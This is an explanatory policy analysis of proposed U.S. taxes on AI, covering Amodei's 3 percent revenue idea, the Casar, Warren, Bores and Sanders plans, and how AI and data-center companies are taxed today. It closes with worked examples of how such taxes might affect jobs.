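The 3 percent figure comes from an interview with Dario Amodei in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). It was published on May 28, less than two weeks before Yang first mentioned an AI tax in his newsletter. Amodei called his idea a "token tax". Each time an AI company made money from someone using its model, perhaps 3 percent of that revenue would go to the government to be "redistributed in some way". He added that this was obviously not in his economic interest.

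The government could collect that tax without counting tokens, chips or kilowatt-hours. Two companies with the same sales would owe the same amount even if one used ten times as much computing. The tax matches option 16 in Ramzanali's list, the AI revenue tax, better than option 17, the token tax. Writers who say Yang wants to tax computing power are therefore describing a different tax from the one he has endorsed most clearly.

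Yang seems to want a higher rate than Amodei's 3 percent. In the April interview with Prof G Markets, a speaker calls 3 percent a start but says it "in my opinion would be too low". The published transcript does not label the speakers, but the context points to Yang. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed 10 percent of what customers pay for tokens, which The AI Daily Brief describes as roughly what employers already pay in payroll taxes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Weinberg's company is willing to pay it. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has a draft that would tax AI companies' revenue at progressive rates, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Companies could not deduct this tax from their profits when calculating their corporate income tax.

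The AI company sends in the tax, and one advantage of taxing revenue is that accountants already audit it. A company could still lower its reported AI revenue by bundling an AI assistant into an office software subscription and claiming that customers are paying for the other software, or by selling AI cheaply to a subsidiary that resells it as something else. Amodei's version would not tax use that brings in no money, such as a free chatbot or a company's use of its own model.

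A revenue tax can also fall on the same AI more than once. Suppose a developer sells $100 of AI to a software company, which builds it into a product and sells that to a bank for $150. If both count as AI companies, a 3 percent tax takes $3 from the developer and $4.50 from the software company, for a total of 5 percent of the final price. A company that makes both the model and the product pays only once, so the tax favors large companies that do both over smaller firms that buy AI. A value-added tax avoids this by giving each business credit for the tax on what it buys.

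### One company under each tax

A hypothetical provider has 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, or $3 billion in all. Each chip runs for 7,500 hours a year and uses 1 kilowatt, including cooling, so the company uses 750 million chip-hours and 750 million kilowatt-hours. It sells a quadrillion tokens at $5 per million, for revenue of $5 billion. The rates in the table are set so that each tax initially costs the company $150 million.

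Suppose an AI company's models become six times more efficient, so each token needs only a sixth as much computing. In one case, the company keeps its price the same, sells the same number of tokens and keeps the savings. In the other, competition forces the price down to a sixth, so customers buy three times as many tokens.

| Tax base | Rate | Tax at first | Company keeps the savings | Price falls, use triples |
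|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 5% of value a year | $150 million | $25 million | $75 million |
| Chip-hours or electricity | 20 cents per hour or kilowatt-hour | $150 million | $25 million | $75 million |
| Tokens | 15 cents per million | $150 million | $150 million | $450 million |
| Revenue | 3% | $150 million | $150 million | $75 million |

The first row assumes that the company sells the chips it no longer needs. Until it does, it still owes the full $150 million.

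If the company keeps the savings, a tax on computing raises five-sixths less, even though customers use as much AI as before and the company is richer. If the price falls as fast as the need for computing, receipts from a tax on computing and a tax on revenue fall together. The amount raised by the per-token charge triples, and its share of the company's revenue rises from 3 percent to 18 percent, which is why falling token prices are a common objection to a fixed charge. The per-token charge is also the only one of these taxes that stays the same for a given task, if the task still takes as many tokens.

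*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The estimate covers the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, and the cost of running a finished model may fall at a different rate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A tax on training would therefore collect little extra from a company whose models were getting much better through improved methods.

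A computing tax is not necessarily losing its base today. If models become six times more efficient but use grows more than sixfold, the industry needs more chips. Companies expect to spend about $1 trillion on AI infrastructure, which suggests that they expect something like that growth. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The danger is that Congress, which does not change tax rates every year, would have to keep adjusting the rate as the technology changes.

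The company in this example would owe $7.5 million, or 0.15 percent of its revenue, at the 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in Salinas's bill. That is one-twentieth of what it would pay under the 3 percent tax that Yang seems to find too low.

### The Casar, Warren and Bores plans

Only one of the three best-known plans close to Yang's is a bill that sets a tax rate. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, first described that plan in May 2026. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) wanted to measure both tokens and the computing power behind them, so that companies could not cheat on the token count. He also wanted a higher rate for big corporations' use of AI than for individuals' use, whereas Korinek and Lockwood would exempt the corporations.

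By August he had replaced computing power with revenue. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, a company that develops, modifies or sells access to certain large AI models would pay an annual tax of 2 percent of the market value of its tokens or 3 percent of what it receives for AI services, including some dealings with related companies, whichever is larger. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar explained that the government could fall back on revenue if companies rapidly changed the definition of a token.

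In practice, the tax would usually be based on revenue. The hypothetical provider sells $5 billion of tokens at market prices, so it would owe $100 million based on tokens or $150 million based on revenue, and would pay the larger amount. The tax would be based on tokens only if a company's tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its revenue. That could happen if the provider also gave away $5 billion of tokens through a free chatbot, which would raise the token amount to $200 million. This assumes that free tokens count. PolicyRisk refers to tokens "processed", which would include free ones, but *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to tokens that companies sell.

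For most companies, the tax in the leading token-tax bill would start at 3 percent of revenue, the rate Amodei suggested. The rates would rise once U-4, an unemployment measure that includes people who have given up on finding work, passed 5 percent. U-4 was 4.4 percent in October, so the lowest rates would apply today, and roughly a million more people would have to be out of work before the rates rose. If two million office workers could not find new jobs, which is the lowest reading of Yang's forecast, the rates would go up.

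The unemployment rate is a crude trigger for a tax on AI. A banking crisis would raise unemployment too, so AI companies would pay more in a recession they had not caused. The rate could also miss the harm that has appeared so far. A graduate who cannot find office work and takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to school and stops looking for work is usually not counted as unemployed.

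All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, which would make grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and building houses. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health coverage and paid leave. Casar prefers this to a small universal basic income, which he calls "dystopic", so he disagrees with Yang about the tax's purpose even though they support similar taxes.

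Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026, and the House sent it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee (U.S. Congress, 2026). PolicyRisk lists three cosponsors and no votes. If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and Casar will have to introduce it again.

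Warren's plan is much less specific. In a Time op-ed in late May, she proposed starting with an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, while leaving room for "bigger and bolder proposals". The Hill reports that she also wants to update corporate taxes and create a wealth tax, and to spend the money on free education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance. Her energy tax is Ramzanali's option 3, and her corporate and wealth tax proposals fall under his general tax reforms, options 31 and 33.

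Alex Bores's AI dividend is not a tax base, and the hosts of Hard Fork mentioned no rate or funding source for it. Almost any of Ramzanali's 34 options could fund a dividend. The closest fit is option 24, public ownership, which would produce literal dividends. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has a bill of that kind. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies, and Sanders estimates that the shares would at first pay about $1,000 a year per person, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

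| Plan | Tax base | Rate | Trigger | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | AI revenue or token value (options 16 and 17) | 3% or 2%, whichever yields more | None to start; rates rise when U-4 passes 5% | Public-interest jobs | Bill in House committees |
| Warren | Data center energy first (option 3) | Not set | None stated | Education, jobs guarantee, unemployment insurance | Op-ed |
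| Bores | Not specified on Hard Fork | Not specified | Certain harms from AI | Payments to the public | Campaign platform |
| Yang | AI revenue (option 16) | 3% as a start | None stated | Chiefly a universal basic income | No bill |

### What counts as AI

Any of these taxes needs a legal definition of what it taxes. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the American Action Forum, a policy group: "What counts as one robot?" He asked the same about a token. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Faivre and Cen attribute the difficulty to AI being intangible, easy to move and often embedded in other services. For example, an email program that completes users' sentences contains AI, though few of its customers would say they had bought AI.

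Lawmakers can narrow the definition with a threshold. The Sanders bill covers companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI businesses. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* says these include data centers, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics and the sale of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The receipts threshold works reasonably well because it spares small companies and accountants can check it, but a training threshold goes out of date. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold. If Congress had used the same threshold for a tax, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been exempt. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high, so the government could not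 rely on outsiders to catch a company that understated its figure.

Google designs chips, runs data centers, trains models and puts them into its own products, much of it without selling anything to an outsider. A tax on chips or electricity would cover all of this in-house use. A revenue tax would cover it only if the law assigned a price to what one part of the company provides to another, as the related-company rule in Casar's bill is meant to do. Sanders would go further and make companies with other lines of business separate out their AI operations. Assigning prices inside a company is a familiar problem in international tax, and large companies have long experience in setting those prices to their own advantage.

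Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. A bank that runs one on its own servers buys no tokens, so there is no seller to tax. Casar's bill would charge the company using the model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. That condition comes closer than anything else in these plans to taxing what Yang objects to, and it is the hardest to enforce. Dismissing 500 clerks after installing a model leaves evidence, but a company that recruits fewer graduates can blame slow business, and the Stanford researchers found most of the gap in reduced recruitment.

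**Foreign data centers.** An American tax on chips or electricity would raise costs for a data center in Virginia but not for one in Canada, even if both served the same bank in New York. A tax on AI sold to American customers would treat both alike and would not burden American companies' sales abroad. Paper Notes compares this to a value-added tax, which governments collect where the customer is. Foreign providers would have to register and pay, as European countries already require of companies that sell digital services from abroad. Korinek and Lockwood recommend that countries coordinate so that no provider pays twice or escapes the tax. A company could still avoid it by renting plain computing time overseas and running an open-weight model on it.

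**Medicine and research.** Casar's bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses. Exempting a user is manageable, because a university could show its AI provider a certificate, as shops do in many states to buy goods for resale without paying sales tax. It is harder to exempt a purpose, because the provider often cannot tell what its tokens are used for. A hospital might use one model, under one contract, to read scans and to replace its billing clerks. An exemption for hospitals would also cover the AI use that replaced the clerks, while an exemption for medical uses would require the hospital to account for medical and billing use separately and the government to trust those accounts. A tax on chips could exempt a university's own cluster, but not a cloud chip that serves a cancer researcher and an insurance company at different times.

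## What AI firms pay in tax now, compared with employers of people

In arguing for a new tax, Yang says the biggest AI companies pay taxes that are "nowhere near commensurate" with the value AI will generate and absorb, and that the government should stop taxing labor.

Whether AI companies pay little tax depends on what their taxes are measured against, and Yang hasn't said what he would use. Microsoft pays a low rate on a large profit. OpenAI has billions of dollars in revenue but no profit to tax. Investors may value Anthropic at $2 trillion, mostly for profits it has yet to make. The future value of AI is larger still, because it includes what customers gain from cheap AI, which AI companies don't receive.

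### How a growing company can owe nothing

The federal corporate income tax is 21 percent of profit, which is revenue minus costs such as wages, electricity and rented computing. The tax does not apply to revenue itself or to a company's market value.

The rules for equipment matter most for AI because chips and other gear make up most of the cost of a data center, about 80 percent according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Companies ordinarily deduct the cost of a machine over several years. The 2025 tax law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, lets them deduct all of it in the first year, which tax specialists call expensing. This restored a rule from the 2017 tax law that Congress had been phasing out, as *Corporations to claim $16B from retroactive GOP tax break, federal report says* (Senator Warren's office, 2025) explains. Companies can also deduct the cost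 of American research at once, but they still deduct the cost of buildings other than factories over three to four decades.

When a company's deductions exceed its income, it has a tax loss. It can carry that loss forward indefinitely and use it to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in a later year.

Suppose a company buys $9 billion of chips in each of its first three years and none after that, and each chip lasts three years. In its accounts for shareholders, the company spreads the cost of the chips over three years, but on its tax return it deducts the full cost in the year it buys them.

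| Year | Revenue | Left after running costs | Chips bought | Profit in the accounts | Taxable income after past losses | Tax | Tax as share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 4% |
| 4 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 8.4 | 1.76 | 29% |
| 5 | 22.5 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 1.89 | 32% |

The company reports a profit every year but pays no tax for two years. Over the five years it pays $3.78 billion, or 21 percent of its $18 billion profit, so the government collects the full amount, but late. If the company had kept buying more chips each year, new deductions would have kept delaying the tax.

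Delaying a tax is worth much less to a company than being exempt from it. Deducting the price of a $100,000 chip saves $21,000 in tax, whether the company deducts it all at once, which is called expensing, or over several years. If the saving came in five equal yearly parts, starting now, and the company could earn 7 percent on its money, those parts would be worth about $18,400 today. Expensing is therefore worth about $2,600 more per chip, and counting the whole first-year saving as a gift to the company greatly overstates the benefit.

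Amodei's 3 percent tax on revenue would collect $300 million from this company in its first year and $600 million in its second. It would also collect from a company that was really losing money.

### What the profitable companies pay

Nvidia sells AI chips, and Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta run many of the largest data centers. The table compares each company's US profit before tax with its current federal income tax, the amount it calculates it owes for the year. The figures cover fiscal years ending in January 2026 for Nvidia and June 2026 for Microsoft, and calendar 2025 for the others.

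| Company | US profit before tax | Current federal tax | Rate | Shortfall from 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $123 billion | $19 billion | 15.5% | $6.8 billion |
| Alphabet | $141 billion | $11 billion | 7.9% | $18.4 billion |
| Meta | $79 billion | $2.8 billion | 3.6% | $13.7 billion |
| Microsoft | about $100 billion | $2.5 billion | 2.4% | $18.7 billion |
| Amazon | $89 billion | $1.2 billion | 1.4% | $17.4 billion |

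Most of these figures come from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group that works from companies' annual reports. Ramzanali collects ITEP's tax rates for the four data center companies. The shortfalls come from ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026). *Nvidia's Tax Bill Shows It's Not Just Zero-Tax Corporations* (Gardner 2026) gives the profits of Nvidia and Alphabet, and *Meta's Federal Tax Rate Hits an All-Time Low* (Gardner 2026) gives Meta's. Amazon's profit and tax come from Quartz. Microsoft's profit is calculated from its tax rate and shortfall.

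Yang's complaint is largely right about the four data center companies when tax is measured against profit. Together these companies, the biggest spenders on AI, owed about 4.3 percent of their profits in tax. According to ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less*, the rate across 706 profitable American corporations was 10.4 percent, which is well below the official rate and the lowest in more than 40 years of such studies. Without these four and Nvidia, it would have been about 12 percent.

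Spending on AI is a large part of the reason big tech companies are paying less tax. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft's current tax fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in one year while its income rose sharply. Amazon's fell from $9 billion to $1.2 billion while its profit rose 45 percent. Much of these companies' profit comes from older businesses, such as Amazon's stores and Alphabet's advertising. When Alphabet deducts the cost of a new data center, it pays less tax on its advertising profits, so for now its AI business is reducing the government's revenue.

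The Treasury also loosened a Biden-era minimum tax that would have reduced the benefit when a big company's tax rate fell too low. Meta told investors in April that this change alone had saved it billions of dollars.

Faler reports that federal corporate tax receipts are down 25 percent, or $96 billion, after a 15 percent fall the year before. AI did not cause the whole drop, because companies have also finished paying the 2017 tax law's one-time charge on foreign profits, and tariff refunds have muddled the figures. Nobody can separate out AI's effect until companies file their annual returns.

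ITEP counts the gap between a company's tax and 21 percent of its profit as tax breaks, including tax the company will pay later. But some of the breaks are permanent. Nvidia saved $4.2 billion through a deduction for income from foreign customers and $1.9 billion through tax credits, and will never owe that money. It saved only $800 million from the new rule on research costs, the one item on ITEP's list that clearly just delays tax. ITEP's *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* describes how Meta claims the research credit, which is meant for experiments and also lowers tax permanently, on equipment for its data centers.

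Another $1.4 billion of Nvidia's saving came from executives' stock options. A company deducts the value of the stock its employees receive, which is often more than the expense it reports in its accounts, and the employees normally pay income tax on that value. To save $1.4 billion, Nvidia needed about $6.7 billion of extra deductions. At the top rate of 37 percent, executives would owe almost $2.5 billion on that amount, more than the company saved.

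A company's tax for a year also differs from the cash it pays that year, because some payments are for other years. Meta's federal tax for 2025 was $2.8 billion, but it paid the government about $4.1 billion during the year. Using the cash figure would raise Meta's rate to about 5 percent, which is still very low.

### What the model developers pay

According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, are not profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax.

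OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to the summary of its audited accounts in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, are the best evidence on OpenAI. If its loss for tax purposes was about the same, OpenAI could use that loss to save about $4.4 billion in tax on later profits.

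Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, which supplies most of OpenAI's computing and owns part of the company. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it collected from customers. Microsoft spends heavily on chips, which it can deduct at once, and much of that money becomes profit at Nvidia. Nvidia has few factories or data centers to deduct, so it pays closer to the full rate. Its $19 billion tax bill was larger than those of the four data center companies combined. A tax on model developers alone would miss most of the industry's current profit.

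Anthropic is a harder case because it is close to breaking even. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tully's account of the filing for its planned stock market listing. It reported a loss of $80 billion for the same six months of 2026, but almost all of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Companies generally can't deduct such a paper loss from their taxable income. Excluding that loss and some other items, including stock compensation for employees, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion.

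An updated filing showed that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the return to a loss. Ramzanali's explanation that Anthropic pays nothing because it is unprofitable is a little too simple, because the company has had a profitable quarter and losses from earlier years would still shelter most of a profitable year's income. If it had $1 billion of taxable income and enough past losses, it would owe tax on $200 million, or $42 million.

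A 3 percent tax on revenue would have cost Anthropic $510 million in the third quarter and nearly doubled its operating loss. A company with a steady 14 percent profit margin would pay about as much under the same tax as it would under the ordinary corporate tax at the full rate.

Anthropic will probably have large deductions for years. Its commitments to pay for computing came to $895.4 billion in the updated filing. Until now it has mostly rented its computing, and it spent just $482 million on equipment and other capital in half a year. Tully reports that it plans to buy some of its own chips. It could then use expensing as heavily as Amazon does.

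### Tax compared with market value and future value

In April 2026, the five profitable companies had a combined market value of about $16.6 trillion, based on figures in IBTimes UK's *Disney and Tesla Among 88 Major US Firms*. Their federal tax equaled 0.2 percent of that value. Even if they had paid the full 21 percent of profit, it would have been only 0.7 percent. Any company that investors expect to grow looks undertaxed when its tax is compared with its market value.

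Market value is more useful as a forecast. It is roughly what investors would pay today for all the profit they expect a company to make after tax. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion and eventually pays 21 percent of its profits in tax, then investors expect it to pay taxes worth about $530 billion in today's money. If it pays only 4.3 percent, as the data center companies do now, the taxes would be worth about $90 billion. Yang's claim about the future depends on whether the low rates are temporary. Expensing alone would keep them low only while investment keeps growing fast, but the credits and the deduction for foreign customers would remain afterward.

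The current tax system would collect some revenue from an AI boom even without a new tax. Writing for Yale's Budget Lab, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* that rapid growth from AI could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030. They warn that the gain may be smaller, depending on how the growth is divided between owners of capital and workers. Korinek and Lockwood, cited by Ramzanali, estimate that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor. A shift of income from wages to profits can therefore reduce revenue.

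### A $100,000 salary and $100,000 of AI

Yang's proposal to stop taxing labor depends on the difference between what AI firms and employers of people pay in tax. For a single worker without children who earns $100,000 in 2026 and claims the standard deduction, the employer pays 7.65 percent for Social Security and Medicare, plus $42 for federal unemployment insurance. The worker pays another 7.65 percent, plus income tax.

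Another company that spends $100,000 on Anthropic's models owes no payroll tax on that money. Anthropic would owe corporate tax on any profit from the sale. At its second-quarter profit margin of 8.4 percent, and with no past losses to deduct, that tax would be about $1,800. At its third-quarter margin, it would owe nothing.

| Federal tax | $100,000 salary | $100,000 of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's payroll and unemployment tax | $7,692 | None |
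| Worker's payroll tax | $7,650 | None |
| Worker's income tax | $13,170 | None |
| Seller's corporate tax | None | $0 to about $1,800 |
| Total | $28,512 | $0 to about $1,800 |

Both buyers deduct what they spend, so the corporate tax doesn't favor either of them at that stage.

The table exaggerates the gap because Anthropic pays most of the $100,000 to other people and companies. In the second quarter, it spent about $48,000 of every $100,000 in sales on computing, and the companies that supplied the computing owe tax on their profits. Some of the rest went to Anthropic's employees. If they received $20,000, they and Anthropic would owe about $5,300 at the rates used in the table. That would bring the total tax for the AI to perhaps $7,000, a quarter of the total for the salary.

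Yang is right that the government collects much more when a company hires a person. His figure of 7 to 10 percent for an employer's payroll and unemployment taxes is also accurate. His claim that almost half of the money spent on a worker never reaches the worker is too high for someone on this salary. Adding $10,000 for health insurance and $5,000 for state income tax brings the share to about 37 percent.

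Most of the $28,512 has little direct effect on the employer's costs. If Congress abolished the income tax, this worker would take home another $13,170 and the employer's costs would stay the same, at least until wages adjusted. To make people cheaper to hire right away, Congress would have to cut the $7,692 the employer pays. A 3 percent tax on the AI would add $3,000 to its price, assuming Anthropic passed it on in full, offsetting less than half of the employer's tax. These figures don't show whether a change of that size would lead companies to hire.

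In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the researchers behind the Stanford study of young workers, imagined two businesses that each use AI to make a $1 billion profit. One employs 1,000 people and the other employs nobody. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but only the first brings in payroll taxes and its workers' income taxes.

If each worker earns $100,000, those extra taxes come to $28.5 million, on top of $210 million in corporate tax. The business without workers would produce 12 percent less federal tax, a smaller gap than the example suggests. With 10,000 workers, the taxes on wages would exceed the corporate tax. The example also assumes that both businesses make the same profit, so the one with employees creates more income in total, which accounts for some of its extra tax.

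### Does the tax system favor machines?

In a 2020 paper, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that labor faced an effective tax rate of around 25 percent, while equipment and software faced about 5 percent. Supporters of AI taxes still cite those numbers. Michel disputes them and says the paper's discussants found numerous flaws in its methods. He argues that capital and labor bear roughly similar taxes overall.

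His best argument is that letting companies deduct a machine in the year they buy it, known as expensing, is equal treatment and not a subsidy, because employers also deduct wages in the year they pay them. If a company spends $100 on a chip and saves $21 in tax, the chip costs it $79. If the chip earns $110 a year later, the company pays $23.10 in tax and keeps $86.90, which is 10 percent more than $79. It would have made the same 10 percent with no tax. If the chip had earned $200 instead, the company would have kept $158, double its $79, and the government would have collected $42, double the $21 it gave up in the first year.

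The government is in effect a partner with a 21 percent stake. Michel is right that it takes its full share of any unusually high profits, provided the company eventually pays the full rate. But the example also shows why economists calculate such low tax rates for equipment. The tax does not reduce the return on the chip, whereas a worker owes tax on every extra dollar of salary. Michel answers that people invest savings from wages that were already taxed, so taxing an ordinary return taxes the same earnings twice. That is a serious argument for taxing savings lightly, but in making it Michel concedes that the company's tax on ordinary returns is close to zero.

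Expensing becomes a subsidy when the company borrows, a case Michel does not discuss. Suppose the company borrows the $100 at 8 percent and the chip earns $108, just enough to repay the loan with interest and leave no profit. The company saves $21 in tax when it buys the chip and, after deducting the interest, owes $21 a year later, so it has in effect had an interest-free loan of $21 from the government for a year. The law limits interest deductions, but Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* finds that the tax code still subsidizes borrowing for AI data centers.

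If workers bear most of the employer's payroll tax, as Michel argues, the tax does little to push companies toward machines. This is probably roughly true over many years. But an employer deciding whether to hire this month has to treat salaries as largely fixed and pay $7,692 in tax on top of a $100,000 salary. Michel's argument therefore weakens Yang's case for permanently cutting the tax to save jobs more than it weakens the case for a temporary cut.

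The newer estimates he offers are hard to compare:

| What it measures | Labor | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, effective rate | about 25% | about 5% (equipment and software) |
| US Treasury, average federal rate | 17% | not given |
| Kyle Pomerleau, average effective rate on investment | not given | mid-20s to mid-30s |
| Top federal rate in law | 40.8% | about 40% (shares in a corporation) |

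The Treasury's 17 percent is an average across all workers, including low earners who owe little income tax. Federal taxes make up 26 percent of the cost of employing the worker with a $100,000 salary, and Yang is mostly worried about workers in jobs like that. Pomerleau's paper dates from 2022, before the law that sharply cut the data center companies' taxes.

The top tax rates on capital and labor match. Michel gets about 40 percent for capital by taking 21 percent from the profit and then up to 23.8 percent from what is left when shareholders receive a dividend or sell their shares. If the company pays 4.3 percent instead of the full 21, the combined rate falls to 27 percent, or to 4.3 percent if the shareholder never sells. The capital of the biggest data center companies is therefore taxed less than labor at present, though Michel may be right that capital in general bears similar taxes.

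Other specialists agree that there is a gap but doubt that an AI tax is the way to close it. Patel and Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy quotes, say that income from capital is "already taxed more lightly than labor" and want Congress to change how it taxes all capital. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* reaches a similar conclusion. A broader reform would cover landlords and oil companies as well as Anthropic, and Congress would not have to define AI.

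### Investors, employees and customers

An AI company's tax bill doesn't include the taxes other people pay because of it. Its engineers, for example, owe income tax on their salaries and stock. If the stock makes them rich, the government may collect a great deal from them while the company owes nothing.

Investors pay tax less reliably. They owe tax on gains in their shares' value only when they sell, and if they die first, their heirs can sell without owing tax on the earlier gain. Pension funds and university endowments pay little or nothing, and foreign shareholders usually owe no American tax on their gains.

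Customers matter most if AI replaces workers on the scale that Yang expects. Suppose an employer replaces the worker earning $100,000 with AI that costs $50,000. The government loses $28,512 until the worker finds another job. The employer's profit rises by the $57,692 it saves, and it owes $12,115 in tax on that at the full rate. If it pays the rest to shareholders who all owe the top rate, they owe another $10,847. The government would then recover $22,962, about four-fifths of what it lost, and taxes from the AI company, its employees and its suppliers might make up the difference.

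If the employer's tax rate is as low as Amazon's and its shareholders are pension funds, the government recovers less than $1,000 from the employer and its shareholders. If competition forces the employer to pass its savings on through lower prices, it has no extra profit to tax. But its customers then have more money to spend on other things, and the people who sell those things pay tax.

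## Would the tax preserve jobs?

Yang reasons that governments tax what they want less of, so a tax on AI should leave more work for people. Even firm opponents such as Albrecht, an economist who thinks a compute tax is about as bad as a tax can be, agree that it would slow automation. The two sides disagree about how many jobs it would save and what the country would give up to save them.

### How the tax reaches a hiring decision

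An AI tax protects jobs by raising the price of AI relative to human labor. Workers keep the tasks that AI could do only slightly more cheaply before the tax.

Suppose an employee can write a market report for $50 and an AI model can do it for $49. A tax that adds 3 percent to the price of AI raises the model's cost to $50.47, so the employer gives the report to the employee. If the model costs $48, the tax raises its cost to $49.44, and the employer still uses the model. Whenever the model costs less than about $48.54 before tax, the employee loses the work and the government collects the tax.

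For the model to cost as much as the employee, the tax would have to equal the difference between their costs. If the model writes the report for $5 and the employee costs $50, that is a tax of $45, or 900 percent of the model's cost. Amodei expressed his 3 percent as a share of an AI company's revenue, which includes the tax. On that scale, the tax would have to be 90 percent, because $45 of the $50 charged would go to the government.

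| AI's cost for a $50 task | Tax needed, added to the price | Tax needed, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $49 | 2% | 2% |
| $45 | 11% | 10% |
| $25 | 100% | 50% |
| $5 | 900% | 90% |

Tokens are only part of what AI costs an employer, who also pays for software and for people to check the output. If tokens make up a third of the total, a 3 percent token tax raises the cost of using AI by 1 percent, and it affects proportionally fewer tasks than it would if tokens were the only cost.

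Falling prices would also make the protection temporary. Suppose the cost of using AI for a task fell sixfold each year, which is how fast researchers estimate algorithms are improving. A 3 percent tax would delay the day AI became cheaper than the employee by six days, and a 900 percent tax would delay it by about 15 months. If the cost only halved each year, the delays would be 16 days and a little over three years.

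The tax could also save a task without saving the job of everyone who does it. If an analyst's work consists of 20 equal tasks and the tax keeps only one of them from being automated, a bank with 100 analysts needs only five people to do it.

The tax would affect a company like Oracle differently, which Yang says cut staff to pay for data centers. Such a company may build fewer data centers if the tax lowers the returns it expects from AI, and it would then have less reason to cut staff. But if it has already signed the construction contracts, the tax would leave it with less money and another reason to lay people off.

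### Substitution, scale and who pays

When AI becomes more expensive, employers use more labor in its place, which economists call the substitution effect. But their total costs also rise, so they charge more, sell less and need fewer workers, which is called the scale effect.

Suppose an accounting firm spends $10 million a year on 100 employees and $1 million on AI. A 3 percent tax on the AI adds $30,000, or 0.27 percent, to its costs. If the firm raises its fees to match and its clients buy 1 percent less for every 1 percent increase, the lost business eliminates about a quarter of a job. How much the firm replaces AI with people depends on how easily people can do the AI's work. If its ratio of labor to AI rises by 2 percent for each 1 percent increase in the price of AI, this substitution adds about half a job, for a net gain of about a quarter of a job. If the ratio rises by only 0.5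 percent for each 1 percent increase, the firm ends up with slightly fewer employees than before.

Labor economists have a formula for this, which assumes that wages stay the same:

change in employment = AI's share of costs × (σ − η) × change in the price of AI

σ measures how easily the firm can replace AI with labor, and η measures how strongly its customers react to higher prices. The tax adds jobs only if σ is larger than η, meaning the firm can replace AI with labor more easily than its customers can do without what it sells.

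The tax's effect on jobs will differ by occupation. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, points out that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes makes them more useful. It contrasts AI with cigarettes, which governments tax to reduce smoking. Yang wants fewer workers replaced, but a token tax costs the same whether an employer uses AI to replace a translator or to help one. A uniform tax would therefore raise costs even in occupations where AI helps workers and where, in the Stanford study, employment has held up.

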